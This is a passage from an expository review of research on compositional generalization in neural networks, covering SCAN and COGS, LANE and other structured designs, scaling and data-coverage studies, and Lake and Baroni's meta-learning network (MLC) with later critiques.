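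In a collection of speech addressed to children, Kim and Linzen found over 100 sentences with modifiers on objects and only 13 with modifiers on subjects. The children did hear a few modified subjects, as well as standalone phrases such as "a disk from a game." COGS may therefore require a harder generalization than children ever have to make, and Kim and Linzen left open whether people could make it without such evidence.

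In 2019 Geiger and colleagues proposed a criterion for a fair test, based on an imagined learner that stores the inputs it has seen and their outputs for every step in building a meaning. The training data are fair if they give this learner everything it needs for the test. The criterion depends on the form of the input, so a new noun counts as familiar if other nouns with the same kind of formula have appeared in its place. The "hedgehog" test is therefore fair, but the test with "the cake on the table" as a subject is not, because the phrase's formula has a different form from that of any subject in training. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that all three structural kinds of test in COGS fail the criterion, and that Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025 and called the test of modifiers on subjects ill-posed.

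Moisio and colleagues consider the criterion too strict, and point out that Geiger and colleagues present it in one place as sufficient for fairness and in another as a minimal requirement. Their objection seems right. The lexical tests also depend on the assumption that a noun that has been a subject can be an object, which the data do not require. The structural tests assume the same about whole phrases. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) makes this explicit by examining, for each kind of COGS generalization, which distinctions a learner would have to ignore for the training data to support the expected answer. CFQ's training data do not determine the answer either, but its designers wrote each rule to work the same way in every context, and a learner that assumes this has seen every rule it needs.

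It is harder to explain why networks treat nouns, but not phrases, as interchangeable between subject and object positions. Kim and Linzen suggested that transformers and LSTMs lack a bias toward structure. Moisio and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets. COGS has 403 common nouns, and hundreds of them appear in training as both subjects and objects, which is good evidence that nouns are interchangeable. The training data contains very few ways of building a noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues call the number of different ways to build a type of phrase its type diversity. They varied it by adding adjectives, plurals and other features to COGS and SLOG and by generating over a hundred versions of SCAN. Generalization improved with type diversity, and the relationship was equally strong for lexical and structural cases.

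If this holds up, the gap between lexical and structural scores comes more from the training sets than from transformers. Wu and colleagues' experiment with "a leaf painting the spaceship" fits this explanation, since adding a second kind of modifier to the training set raised the transformer's accuracy from 0% to 82.7% on a structure it had never handled. But the evidence so far comes from small networks and artificial languages, and Moisio and colleagues say that the benefits of diversity contradict the CFQ finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. This conflict may be less serious than it looks, because Keysers and colleagues compared different splits of one fixed set of questions. A measure that predicts accuracy across those splits need not predict the effect of adding new kinds of sentence to the training set.

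## What makes a network generalize compositionally: its design, its data or its size?

Kim and Linzen suspected that networks fail on new structures because of their design, while Moisio and colleagues suspected the training sets. Some researchers have tried to fix the design by building variables or grammar into networks, and others have changed the training data or training method of ordinary networks. A third group has made ordinary networks bigger. Each approach has scored high on some test, so comparing them also means considering how much of the answer the researchers supplied and whether the method works on other tests.

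### A network with variables

*Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020) introduced LANE, a network that can store part of a response under a variable. Its Composer picks out a phrase in the command, and its Solver, a small sequence-to-sequence network, translates the phrase into actions. LANE then replaces the phrase with a variable, keeps the translation in memory, and repeats the process on the shortened command.

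Take the SCAN command "run opposite left after walk twice", for which the right response is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN RUN. After a few steps, LANE has replaced "run opposite left" with the variable x, whose stored value is LTURN LTURN RUN, and "walk" with y, whose value is WALK. The command is now "x after y twice", and the rest goes as follows:

1. The Composer picks out "y twice".
2. The Solver translates this as Y Y, where Y stands for the stored value of y. Filling in the value gives WALK WALK.
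3. LANE stores WALK WALK as the new value of y and shortens the command to "x after y".
4. The Solver translates "x after y" as Y X, and filling in the values gives WALK WALK LTURN LTURN RUN.

This procedure removes the difficulty from the "jump" test. Once x replaces the verb, "jump twice" and "walk twice" both become "x twice". The only new thing to learn is that "jump" means JUMP, which the one-word training command teaches.

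Liu and colleagues trained LANE by reinforcement learning, without labels showing which phrases to pick out. In this method, a program scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One part of the score measures how closely the response matches the correct one, and the other rewards generality, measured as the share of translation steps whose output contains only variables. If LANE translates "jump twice" directly as JUMP JUMP, that share is 0. If it translates "jump" as JUMP and then "x twice" as X X, the share is 0.5. Both translations are correct, but generality has a weight of 0.5, so the first scores 1 and the second scores 1.25.

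LANE scored 100% on the "jump", "around right" and length splits of SCAN, and on the SCAN splits with the highest compound divergence, where ordinary networks scored below 7%. Its accuracy also did not fall when the training commands contained "and" at most twice and the test commands contained it up to nine times.

### How much of the answer did the designers supply?

LANE learned for itself what "twice" and "after" mean, but its designers gave it variables, a memory and a procedure that replaces phrases from the inside out, which is how the meaning of a SCAN command builds up. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones it needed. Without the Composer's check on whether a phrase is ready to translate, LANE scored 0% on the "jump" and "around right" tests.

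LANE's training mattered as much as its design. When Liu and colleagues left generality out of the score, LANE still reached 100% on "jump" and on length but got 0% on "around right". This is probably because a rule for "x around left" is enough for the training commands that contain "around left". The generality score gives no credit to that rule, because its output mixes the variable X with the action LTURN. It favors the rule for "x around y", which outputs only variables and also covers "right". LANE also trained on short commands before long ones, and without this ordering it learned nothing, even after several days.

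These failures bear on the 1988 argument because LANE has something close to a classical architecture, with variables and operations that depend on structure, and it could still end up with an arbitrary gap. Chen and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, where a neural network operates a symbolic machine that can store and manipulate sequences and handle nested phrases. The full system scored 100% on SCAN in all five runs. Without the components that sort words and phrases into categories, two runs still reached 100% but three fell to around 20%, so the symbolic machine made a compositional solution available but the network didn't reliably learn it.

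Other researchers gave their networks more specific help. In 2020 Gordon and colleagues built an equivariant network, in which swapping "jump" and "run" in a command always swaps JUMP and RUN in the response. The researchers have to specify which words are interchangeable, which nearly gives the network the answer to the "jump" test, because the training data for that test do not show what kind of word "jump" is. Program synthesis, which searches for explicit rules, needs a hand-written grammar that defines the rules it may consider. A 2019 network called CGPS needs less help. It uses separate representations for basic words such as "jump" and for words such as "twice" that modify them. The table shows percentage accuracy on SCAN.

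| System | What its designers supplied | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | Nothing specific to composition | 1.2 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| CGPS | Separate representations for two kinds of word | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Equivariant network | Lists of interchangeable words | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| Program synthesis | A grammar of possible rules | 100 | 100 | 100 |
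| LANE | Variables, memory and step-by-step replacement | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CGPS and the equivariant network can handle an unfamiliar word but do hardly any better than the ordinary network on long responses. CGPS also scored below 2% on the high-divergence splits. A near-perfect score on "jump" therefore shows only that the designers solved that particular problem. LANE's results are more impressive because it passed tests of different kinds of recombination, though all of those tests come from SCAN or close variants of it.

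### Does built-in structure transfer?

The stack machine shows most clearly that structure built for one task may not suit another. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) compares several systems on SCAN and on the language of string operations that Hupkes and colleagues designed. The stack machine scored about 0% on the string language, even on ordinary test examples, where a plain convolutional network scored 85%. Its operations suited SCAN's navigation commands but were apparently useless for "append" and "echo". These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing system. That system scored 100% on both languages, so built-in structure can transfer between artificial languages if it is general enough.

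Parsers show a similar pattern on English-like sentences. The parser with built-in grammatical structure nearly solved COGS but did much worse on SLOG, though still better than the transformers. Its built-in grammar helped with new structures that its designers had allowed for, but more training examples could not make up for the structures they had left out.

A milder change avoids this risk by leaving out the grammar. A transformer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, and each head pairs one way of searching with one kind of content to retrieve. *Compositional Attention* (Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a picture of coloured shapes. One head finds an object by its colour and retrieves its shape, while another finds an object by its shape and retrieves its location. To find an object by its colour and retrieve its location, the network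 has to learn a third head, even though the first already searches by colour and the second already retrieves locations.

In their version, any search can use any retrieval, so four searches and three retrievals give 12 pairings, compared with four from four ordinary heads. On a visual reasoning test, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.8% on questions about pairs of objects, and from 64.9% to 67.1% on questions about three objects. But the ordinary transformer's score on pairs varied by about five points between runs, and both gains disappeared with a fourth retrieval. So freer recombination inside the network seems to help only a little, if at all.

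### Changing the training instead

Jacob Andreas proposed a method that recombines a network's training examples without changing the network. If two fragments occur in the same context, the method treats them as interchangeable. "Walk" and "jump" both occur as whole commands, so it can turn the command "walk twice" and its output WALK WALK into "jump twice" and JUMP JUMP. Liu and colleagues report that a network trained with these extra examples scored 87% on "jump" and 82% on "around right".

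The equivariant network's designers specify which words are interchangeable, whereas this method infers it from the contexts in which they appear. This works in SCAN because the language has no exceptions. In English, the method could wrongly put "donated" wherever "gave" can go. Swapping phrases also doesn't produce every kind of new combination, and the method helped with only one split of gSCAN.

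Ordinary training choices can matter as much as new examples. Csordás and colleagues more than doubled a transformer's COGS score, mostly by training it longer and encoding positions differently, though only lexical cases improved. The new position encoding is a small design change, so the result doesn't fully separate training from design, but they added nothing that represents grammar.

Their result also weakens many comparisons between special designs and ordinary networks, because undertraining the ordinary network exaggerates the special design's advantage. On the "jump" test, for example, the recurrent network of Bastings and colleagues did better than Lake and Baroni's without any symbolic components, though it still got most of the commands wrong. A fair estimate of how much variables help requires a comparison with the best ordinary network.

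### How many combinations must a network see?

A task with k parts, each of which can take M values, has M^k combinations. With 16 values, three parts give 4,096 combinations and six parts give almost 17 million. A network that needed to see a fixed share of them, such as half, would need 16 times as many for each additional part, which soon becomes infeasible.

Showing every value of every part takes far fewer examples. Sixteen combinations are enough if each one uses a new value for every part, but they do not determine the answers for the other combinations. Suppose each answer is known to be the sum of two hidden numbers, one for A and one for B, and that in training A1 with B1 gives 5 and A2 with B2 gives 9. These examples fit if A1 is 2, B1 is 3, A2 is 4 and B2 is 5, in which case A1 with B2 gives 7. They also fit if A1 is 1 and B1 is 4, with A2 and B2 unchanged, in which case A1 with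 B2 gives 6.

One more example determines the answer. If the learner also sees that A1 with B2 gives 7, then A2 with B1 must give 5 + 9 − 7 = 7, because the new example shares a part with each of the other two, which have none in common. In general, a learner can start from one combination and change one part at a time, which takes 1 + k(M − 1) examples. The table gives the numbers for M = 16.

| Parts (k) | Possible combinations | Examples needed | Share of the total |
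|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 31 | 12% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 46 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 91 | 0.0005% |

The share of possible combinations that a learner must see shrinks towards zero as the number of parts grows. This assumes the learner already knows that the parts combine by addition. A network has to discover how the parts combine, and possibly what they are, so it will need to see more combinations.

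### Scaling up an ordinary network

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested how well an ordinary network generalizes after training on a small share of the possible combinations. A program makes each task by choosing up to K modules from a set of M modules, each of which is a grid of weights. It scales and adds the chosen modules, then uses the sum as the weights of a small network that converts 16 input numbers into 16 outputs. The network being tested, a multilayer perceptron, receives the inputs and a description of the task and has to produce the same outputs. It consists only of layers of units, with no attention, memory or variables.

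The researchers withheld some tasks from training, up to 99.9% of them in one set of experiments. When they withheld the same share from a larger family of tasks, the network generalized better, because more tasks were left for training. The number of training tasks it needed for a nearly perfect score grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, bigger networks also generalized better, even though they have more room to memorize the training tasks one by one.

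The form of the task description made surprisingly little difference. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the network accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on new tasks, whether the description listed the modules, named them in a sentence or scrambled the list in a complicated but reversible way. It scored 97% when the description consisted only of a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs. On another family of tasks, in which an agent in a grid world has to satisfy several preferences at once, accuracy was between 82% and 92%. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons, so design still affected how much data a network needed.

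Generalization depended on how well the training tasks covered the modules. It suffered when the researchers withheld every task that used a particular module, and when they split the modules into two groups that never occurred together, as in the example with hidden numbers. Making a few modules much more common did no harm, but making a few very rare caused a noticeable drop. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can simply memorize the few tasks in which a rare module occurs. SCAN's "jump", which occurs in only one training command, is an extreme case.

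They also proved that a compact solution exists. To imitate any task in the family, a network has to add up the chosen modules, which takes a number of units proportional to M, and then multiply the resulting weights by the inputs. Its units can only produce functions made of straight pieces, so it can't multiply exactly, but it can approximate squares, and xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. With 50 straight pieces, the approximate square of a number between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.0001. The number of pieces depends on the accuracy required and not on M, so the number of units needed grows in proportion to M, although the number of tasks grows like M^K.

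The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, as the researchers acknowledge. They suspect that training often does, because networks tend to settle on simple solutions and memorizing every task would take exponentially more units. Both the proof and the experiments also assume that a short program can describe how the parts combine. This assumption excludes a language made up of idioms and leaves open how many exceptions a network could tolerate.

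### When the data are sufficient and the network still fails

Training data can vary in the number of examples and in the number of different combinations they contain. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied these separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained a standard image-recognition network to name two features of a synthetic image, such as its colour and shape, then tested it on pairs of values it had never seen together.

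In one experiment, each feature had three values, and each value occurred in only one combination. Quadrupling the number of training images made little difference, and accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if every red object in the training set is square and every square is red, the labels "red" and "square" always occur together. Neither a network nor a person could learn from more images of red squares which label refers to colour.

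In a more telling experiment, each of the three values occurred in two combinations, so the training set had six of the nine possible pairs. For example, it might contain red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares. These pairs link all the values together, and they show that "red" refers to something that squares and circles can share. Adequate coverage was not enough for every feature. Accuracy fell by only 3% to 17% for some features, but by around 78% for handwritten digits in new colours. Stopping training too early doesn't explain the failure, because the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

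Accuracy rose with the share of combinations included in training. Below about 10%, the networks did no better than chance on new combinations. Between 25% and 75%, they scored 60% to 80%, and above 75% they scored over 90% on most of the datasets. Their internal vectors also became more orderly as the share grew. In the networks that saw the most combinations, the vector for a red square was close to the sum of one vector for red and another for square.

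Uselis and colleagues proved that with vectors of exactly this kind, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 pairs. The pairs must also connect all the colours and shapes. If the first five colours occur only with the first five shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, the hidden numbers are ambiguous again. However, this vector structure appeared only in networks trained on most of the combinations.

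This seems to conflict with the finding that networks generalized to new tasks after training on less than 1% of the possible tasks. One possible explanation is that the number of distinct combinations in the training data matters more than their share of the total. Three quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is 75 combinations, while 1% of a million tasks is 10,000. Another possible explanation is that Redhardt and colleagues described each task to the network, so it didn't need to find the parts in an image. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

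### Practising parts and practising combinations

Two 2026 studies examine whether language models should practise separate skills or tasks that combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on data structures such as lists and trees. A separate skill might be inserting a number in a list. A combined task might be to start with the list 1, 2, 3 and, counting positions from zero, insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

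Models that practised single operations got better at those but barely improved at sequences of them, while models that practised sequences improved at both. The difference was largest on tasks that require combining the results of separate branches at the end. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual steps, yet those that had practised only the steps fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew longer.

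He and colleagues give two reasons. One is that errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 steps in a row only about 55% of the time. Even a system with perfect rules would have this reliability problem if it occasionally slipped. The other is that a sequence can lead to intermediate states that training on single steps never covered, which is closer to the failures in SCAN.

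Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found something similar with functions that transform strings. When they left one function out of a model's reinforcement learning, extra practice on that function alone did not repair the model's ability to combine it with others, but practice on combinations that included it did. Lake and Baroni's networks had behaved the same way with "jump".

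Kong and colleagues also offer a theory of when written solutions reveal the separate skills behind them. One condition is that each choice recognizably affects what follows. Someone solving 2(x + 3) = 14 may divide first, which gives x + 3 = 7, or expand first, which gives 2x + 6 = 14, so the next line shows which they chose. But if every training example follows the same standard solution, a model can reproduce them all without distinguishing division from the steps that always surround it, which was also the problem with the hidden numbers for A and B.

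Reinforcement learning can help because the model produces varied solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. For example, if a model uses a certain step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in half of those attempts but only 20% of the others, the step occurs in about 22% of the successful attempts. Training on the successful attempts therefore makes the step more common. If the model never tries the step, training cannot reinforce it. The theory gives conditions under which training data can single out reusable parts, but for reinforcement learning to help, the model must already be fairly close to the solution.

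### What "scale solves it" would have to mean

Redhardt and colleagues first called their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and later changed "Scale leads" to "Scaling can lead". The change was justified, because neither more examples of the same combinations nor a larger network by itself solves the problem. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that when they fine-tuned pretrained language models on a task like COGS, larger models generalized no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse.

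The claim can be true only if "scale" includes the number of different combinations in the training data. It then has two parts: a large enough ordinary network learns the compositional solution from a number of combinations that grows far more slowly than M^k, and the data people collect anyway contain enough of the right combinations. Redhardt and colleagues have good evidence for the first part, in artificial tasks with regular rules. They leave the second part open, because nobody knows the process that generates real data well enough to check whether the data cover the right combinations.

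LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of most adjective-noun pairs, including "tiny seat" and "melted apple". The counting argument suggests that such gaps may be harmless, provided that no word is too rare and no group of words is cut off from the others. The image experiments suggest that the gaps matter, since the networks needed most of the combinations. Models pretrained on large image collections fell between these two predictions. When trained on only two combinations per value, the best of them exceeded 90% on at least one feature in every dataset, but none generalized perfectly.

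## Does meta-learning make networks as systematic as people?

Kong and colleagues found that a language model did not learn to combine a function with others by practising that function alone. Ordinary training on SCAN has a similar weakness, because every word keeps one meaning throughout and the network never has to work out what a new word means and use it straight away. Meta-learning trains a network in that skill through a long series of small tasks, each with its own rules.

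### Practising with new meanings

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, tried meta-learning on SCAN with a recurrent network that had an external memory for example commands and their responses. In each training episode, he shuffled the meanings of the four verbs, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. The network received 20 commands with their responses under the current meanings and had to answer 20 others. Because the meanings kept changing, the network had to look them up in its memory.

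Lake trained the network on 23 of the 24 ways to assign four meanings to four verbs, withholding the normal assignment. For the test, he put only the four one-word commands, with their normal meanings, into its memory. The network got 99.95% of the "jump" commands right, while the same network without the memory or the episodes scored 0.03%. In a harder version with 20 extra verbs, where "jump" never meant JUMP during training, the network still scored 98.71%. It scored only 16.64% on the length split.

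Lake's episodes used "jump" in every kind of command, so unlike the original training data, they showed what kind of word it is. The network still had to give the word a new meaning and use it in longer commands. Lake acknowledged that it could do so only with words and actions it had seen in training, which falls short of Marcus's challenge to generalize outside the training space.

### One episode of MLC

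Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, replaced the special memory with a standard transformer and varied the rules as well as the word meanings. They named the procedure meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Each episode has its own made-up language, in which instructions produce rows of coloured circles. These are the 14 study examples from the episode that they used to compare networks with people, with one possible choice of words and colours:

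| Instruction | Response |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red pink pink pink |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |
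| fep kiki dax zup blicket | yellow pink yellow red |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |

A hidden grammar produces the responses. Four words name colours. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. The last four examples show that "kiki" applies after the other two. "Gazzer" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

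A query is an instruction without its response. For "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", the answer builds up as follows:

1. "Gazzer zup fep" gives green red green.
2. "Dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow.
3. "Kiki" puts the second part first, which gives yellow yellow yellow green red green.

In each training episode, a program generates a new grammar with four colour words and three function words and uses it to produce study examples and queries. The transformer receives each query joined to all the study examples in a single string, but never receives the grammar. The training program compares the transformer's response with a target and adjusts the weights. Because the grammar changes between episodes, remembering that "wif" meant "three times" would not help in the next one. The transformer also has to answer some instructions copied from the study examples, which teaches it to look at those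 examples.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by the standards of language models, on 100,000 episodes. They then froze the weights, so whatever the network later learns about "gazzer" exists only in the activity of its units while it processes the input.

The target was the grammar's answer in 80% of cases and was meant to imitate a human mistake in the other 20%. Half of these imitations translated every word as a single colour. The other half applied the grammar but gave each function word with two arguments a 50% chance of swapping them. Lake and Baroni chose these proportions after measuring how often people got the same task right.

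### How people did

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 studied the examples in stages, then answered 10 queries with the examples still on screen. Words and colours differed from person to person, and two of the six available colours never appeared in the examples.

People's responses matched the grammar's exactly 80.7% of the time. A random guess at a two-circle response would be right 2.8% of the time, and a guess at a longer one less often. People were also right 72.5% of the time when the correct response was longer than any in the study examples. In the episode above, for example, the query just worked out needs six circles, and no study response has more than four.

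In 24.4% of their mistakes, people turned each word into one circle, as if "wif" were the name of another colour. Of the mistakes involving the word that works like "kiki", 23.3% kept the order of the words, as in answering "gazzer kiki dax" with green yellow. Lake and Baroni call this preference for keeping the word order "iconic concatenation".

These scores exclude answers from people who could not reproduce the study examples within three attempts, which made up 13% of the data left after the attention checks. The scores therefore describe attentive people who had mastered the examples, but they are still better evidence about human ability than the thought experiments of 1988.

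### Comparing MLC with other models

In the best of ten training runs, the network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer responses. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples scored zero in all ten runs, even though the researchers stopped its training at the point that gave the best test performance.

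The other MLC runs did less well. Lake and Baroni report an average score of 92.9% for the most probable answers, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and say that not every run trained successfully. The network's mistakes were only loosely similar to people's, although it had been trained to make such mistakes. Word-by-word translations made up 56.3% of its errors, more than twice the human share.

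To compare models more finely, Lake and Baroni calculated the probability each one assigned to people's answers. The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, so it is negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A difference of 1 means that one model assigned the whole set of answers about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

They also used an open-ended task in which 29 other people had to guess responses to seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", with no examples. Of these people, 58.6% followed all three of these preferences: one circle per word, circles in the order of the words, and a different meaning for each instruction. Networks trained on some participants' answers then had to predict those of the others.

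| Model | With study examples | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Correct grammar plus random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC with correct targets only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Symbolic model with human preferences | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC with human-like targets | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

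On the task with study examples, the MLC network and the symbolic model with human preferences fit people's answers about equally well. This is expected, because both used the same procedure for generating mistakes. The network had the harder job, since it had to infer the grammar from the examples while the symbolic model was given it. But the human answers do not show which model better explains how people do the task.

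The network clearly outperformed the symbolic model only on the open-ended task. The symbolic model contained only the three preferences that Lake and Baroni gave it, while the network could also learn other regularities in people's answers. Its advantage may therefore come from learning from data, which a more flexible symbolic model could also do.

### Back to SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to SCAN and COGS, shuffling only word meanings between episodes. In COGS, for example, they shuffled the meanings of 406 common nouns. On SCAN, error rates fell from 99.27% to 0.22% for "jump" and from 51.13% to 0.04% for "around right". On the 18 lexical generalization types in COGS, they fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

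The shuffling requires a list of which words belong to the same class. Lake and Baroni argue that a learner could discover these classes from the contexts where words occur, which seems plausible for nouns and verbs. Still, the list is the same kind of help that the equivariant network received. MLC needs less help, because nobody tells the network which action goes with which word.

On the length split of SCAN and the three structural kinds of COGS, MLC's error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni describe these as tests of productivity, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. That description fits long commands and deep nesting, but not modifiers on subjects, since "The cake on the table burned" is no longer than many training sentences. More generally, they say MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its query is unlike its study examples. Shuffling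 words never produces a longer command or a new sentence structure, so the network was not trained on either.

*Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) supports the idea that varied practice is what helps. In its experiments, training a transformer from scratch to answer each problem using other examples placed before it improved compositional generalization, and training on more such problems improved it further. The benefit depended on the network not memorizing the answers, and the changing meanings in MLC are also meant to prevent memorization.

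### Familiar grammars and bad episodes

Lake and Baroni held out 200 episodes for checking the MLC network, each with a grammar that did not occur in training. But a grammar can count as new just because its words or colours differ. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Tim Woydt and colleagues ignored such differences and found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a set of three function rules that also occurred together in training. The network might have memorized these sets and only worked out which word went with which rule.

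This objection does not apply to the episode used with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded its grammar from training, even with other words and colours. They also tested three of their networks on 26 function rules absent from training, and all three scored over 99%. Memorizing whole grammars therefore cannot explain the main result, although training did cover rules of the same general kind.

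Woydt and colleagues then ran each query in the 200 episodes ten times. The network scored 41%, 52% and 54% on the three worst of these episodes. It seems to have been the version that practised human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected, but the errors in the worst episode are still odd. One word in that episode meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The only study example with "twice" was a colour word followed by "thrice" and "twice", with a response of six circles. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a learner could have inferred from the six circles that the other word doubles. The network often treated it as a second word for "thrice".

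Woydt and colleagues attribute this to the task format, because the network must answer at once and cannot check a guess about a word against the study examples. Such a check would rule out "thrice" as the meaning of "twice", since that example would then have nine circles.

### A hundred new queries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the MLC network trained only on correct answers, because it had performed best. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 random queries. They tried each query with every assignment of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, right for some assignments on 24, and never right on 25.

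Some of the 25 may have more than one reasonable answer. Lake and Baroni designed the study examples to settle the order of operations for their own queries, and a random query may need an order that no example shows. Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined one such query, which in the words of the episode above is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". Lake and Baroni had used the same query with "gazzer" in place of "dax", and the network answered it correctly.

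The grammar's answer is green green green yellow green yellow, because "kiki" moves the three green circles from "gazzer wif" to the front. The network gave this answer for 1,993 of the 4,320 assignments, or 46%. If "zup" instead surrounds everything after it, the answer is yellow green green green green yellow. The grammar rules out this reading because "zup" can only take single colour words, but a learner might reasonably guess otherwise. Goodale and Mascarenhas count 1,045 more answers as following this reading, which brings the total for the two readings to 70%.

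Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might be the problem. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 64% when only the grammar's reading counted as correct, and to 86% when either reading did. The fixed order therefore explains part of the failure, but Goodale and Mascarenhas see the network's sensitivity to order as a new weakness, because order should make no difference to someone who has understood the examples.

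Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the study examples. When answers were scored by the grammar's reading and the order was fixed, accuracy was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. Shuffling raised accuracy for every colour, but it still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. An ambiguous query might explain why a learner hesitates between two answers, but not why its choice depends on the colour. This dependence on colour is close to the kind of arbitrary gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have.

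### Rules of the wrong length

In MLC's training, function words always produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with "repeat n times" and found that the network failed when n was 1 or 9. In these cases it failed even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy the response. Accuracy also declined as n rose from 2 to 8.

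Output length may explain part of this. When n is 8, the query worked out earlier needs 11 circles, more than any response the network produced in training. The network applied Lake and Baroni's 26 new rules almost perfectly, and those rules all had eight circles, but each query used the new rule only once.

This does not explain why a word that repeats a colour once should be difficult. It also does not explain why the new networks that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn such a rule at test time, although they had practised with longer and shorter ones. People would presumably have no trouble with "four times" after practising "three times" and "five times". This failure seems the most damaging result, because length four lies within the range of training.

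### Do human mistakes excuse the network's?

People got about a fifth of the queries wrong, so a defender of MLC could say that a model of people need not be perfect. Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that people's competence, what they know, can be systematic even when tiredness or distraction makes their performance uneven. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that this distinction doesn't help MLC, because the network trained only on correct answers is the natural candidate for a model of competence, and it failed their tests.

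The kind of mistake matters more than the number. Woydt and colleagues separate systematic errors, which come from consistently applying a wrong assumption, such as translating word by word, from erratic ones, such as succeeding with green and failing with yellow. Lake and Baroni's data on 25 people, each with different colours, are too sparse to rule out a similar colour effect in people, and Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test their new queries on people. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and they are probably right about the rule of length four, but people might well split between two readings of the ambiguous queries.

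In other respects the network was more consistent than people. Lake and Baroni gave 22 further participants small puzzles that tested whether they assign a new meaning to a new word. The participants did so in 68.2% of their answers, but less often when the examples contained words that shared a meaning or when there were more colours to choose from. A network trained on both earlier tasks did so 98.0% of the time, regardless of either factor. It matched people, at 68.6%, only after training on their answers to the same puzzles.

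Matching people's behaviour would also leave open the 1988 question of what guarantees systematicity. Woydt and colleagues suggest that a training procedure that reliably produced systematic networks would answer it. MLC does not yet do this. Its average score was high, but results varied noticeably between runs, and even its best networks have gaps.

### Might people be meta-learners too?

Russin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning in a meta-trained network. In the outer loop, training changes the weights. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the network learns from the examples in its input. Fodor and Pylyshyn, and later Marcus, may have been right that the outer loop has no bias toward compositional solutions, but the inner loop can still acquire one if the outer loop rewards such solutions.

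The same could be true of people. A child who hears a new verb has good reason to use it correctly in new sentences straight away, and years of such experiences might teach her to learn words compositionally. In support, Lake and Baroni point out that children's ability to combine functions seems to change between infancy and preschool, and that children become better at learning words as they grow older. They also note that mathematics, logic and programming take years of education. They don't claim that children go through anything like 100,000 made-up grammars, and they describe MLC as a model of adult skills rather than of how adults acquired them.

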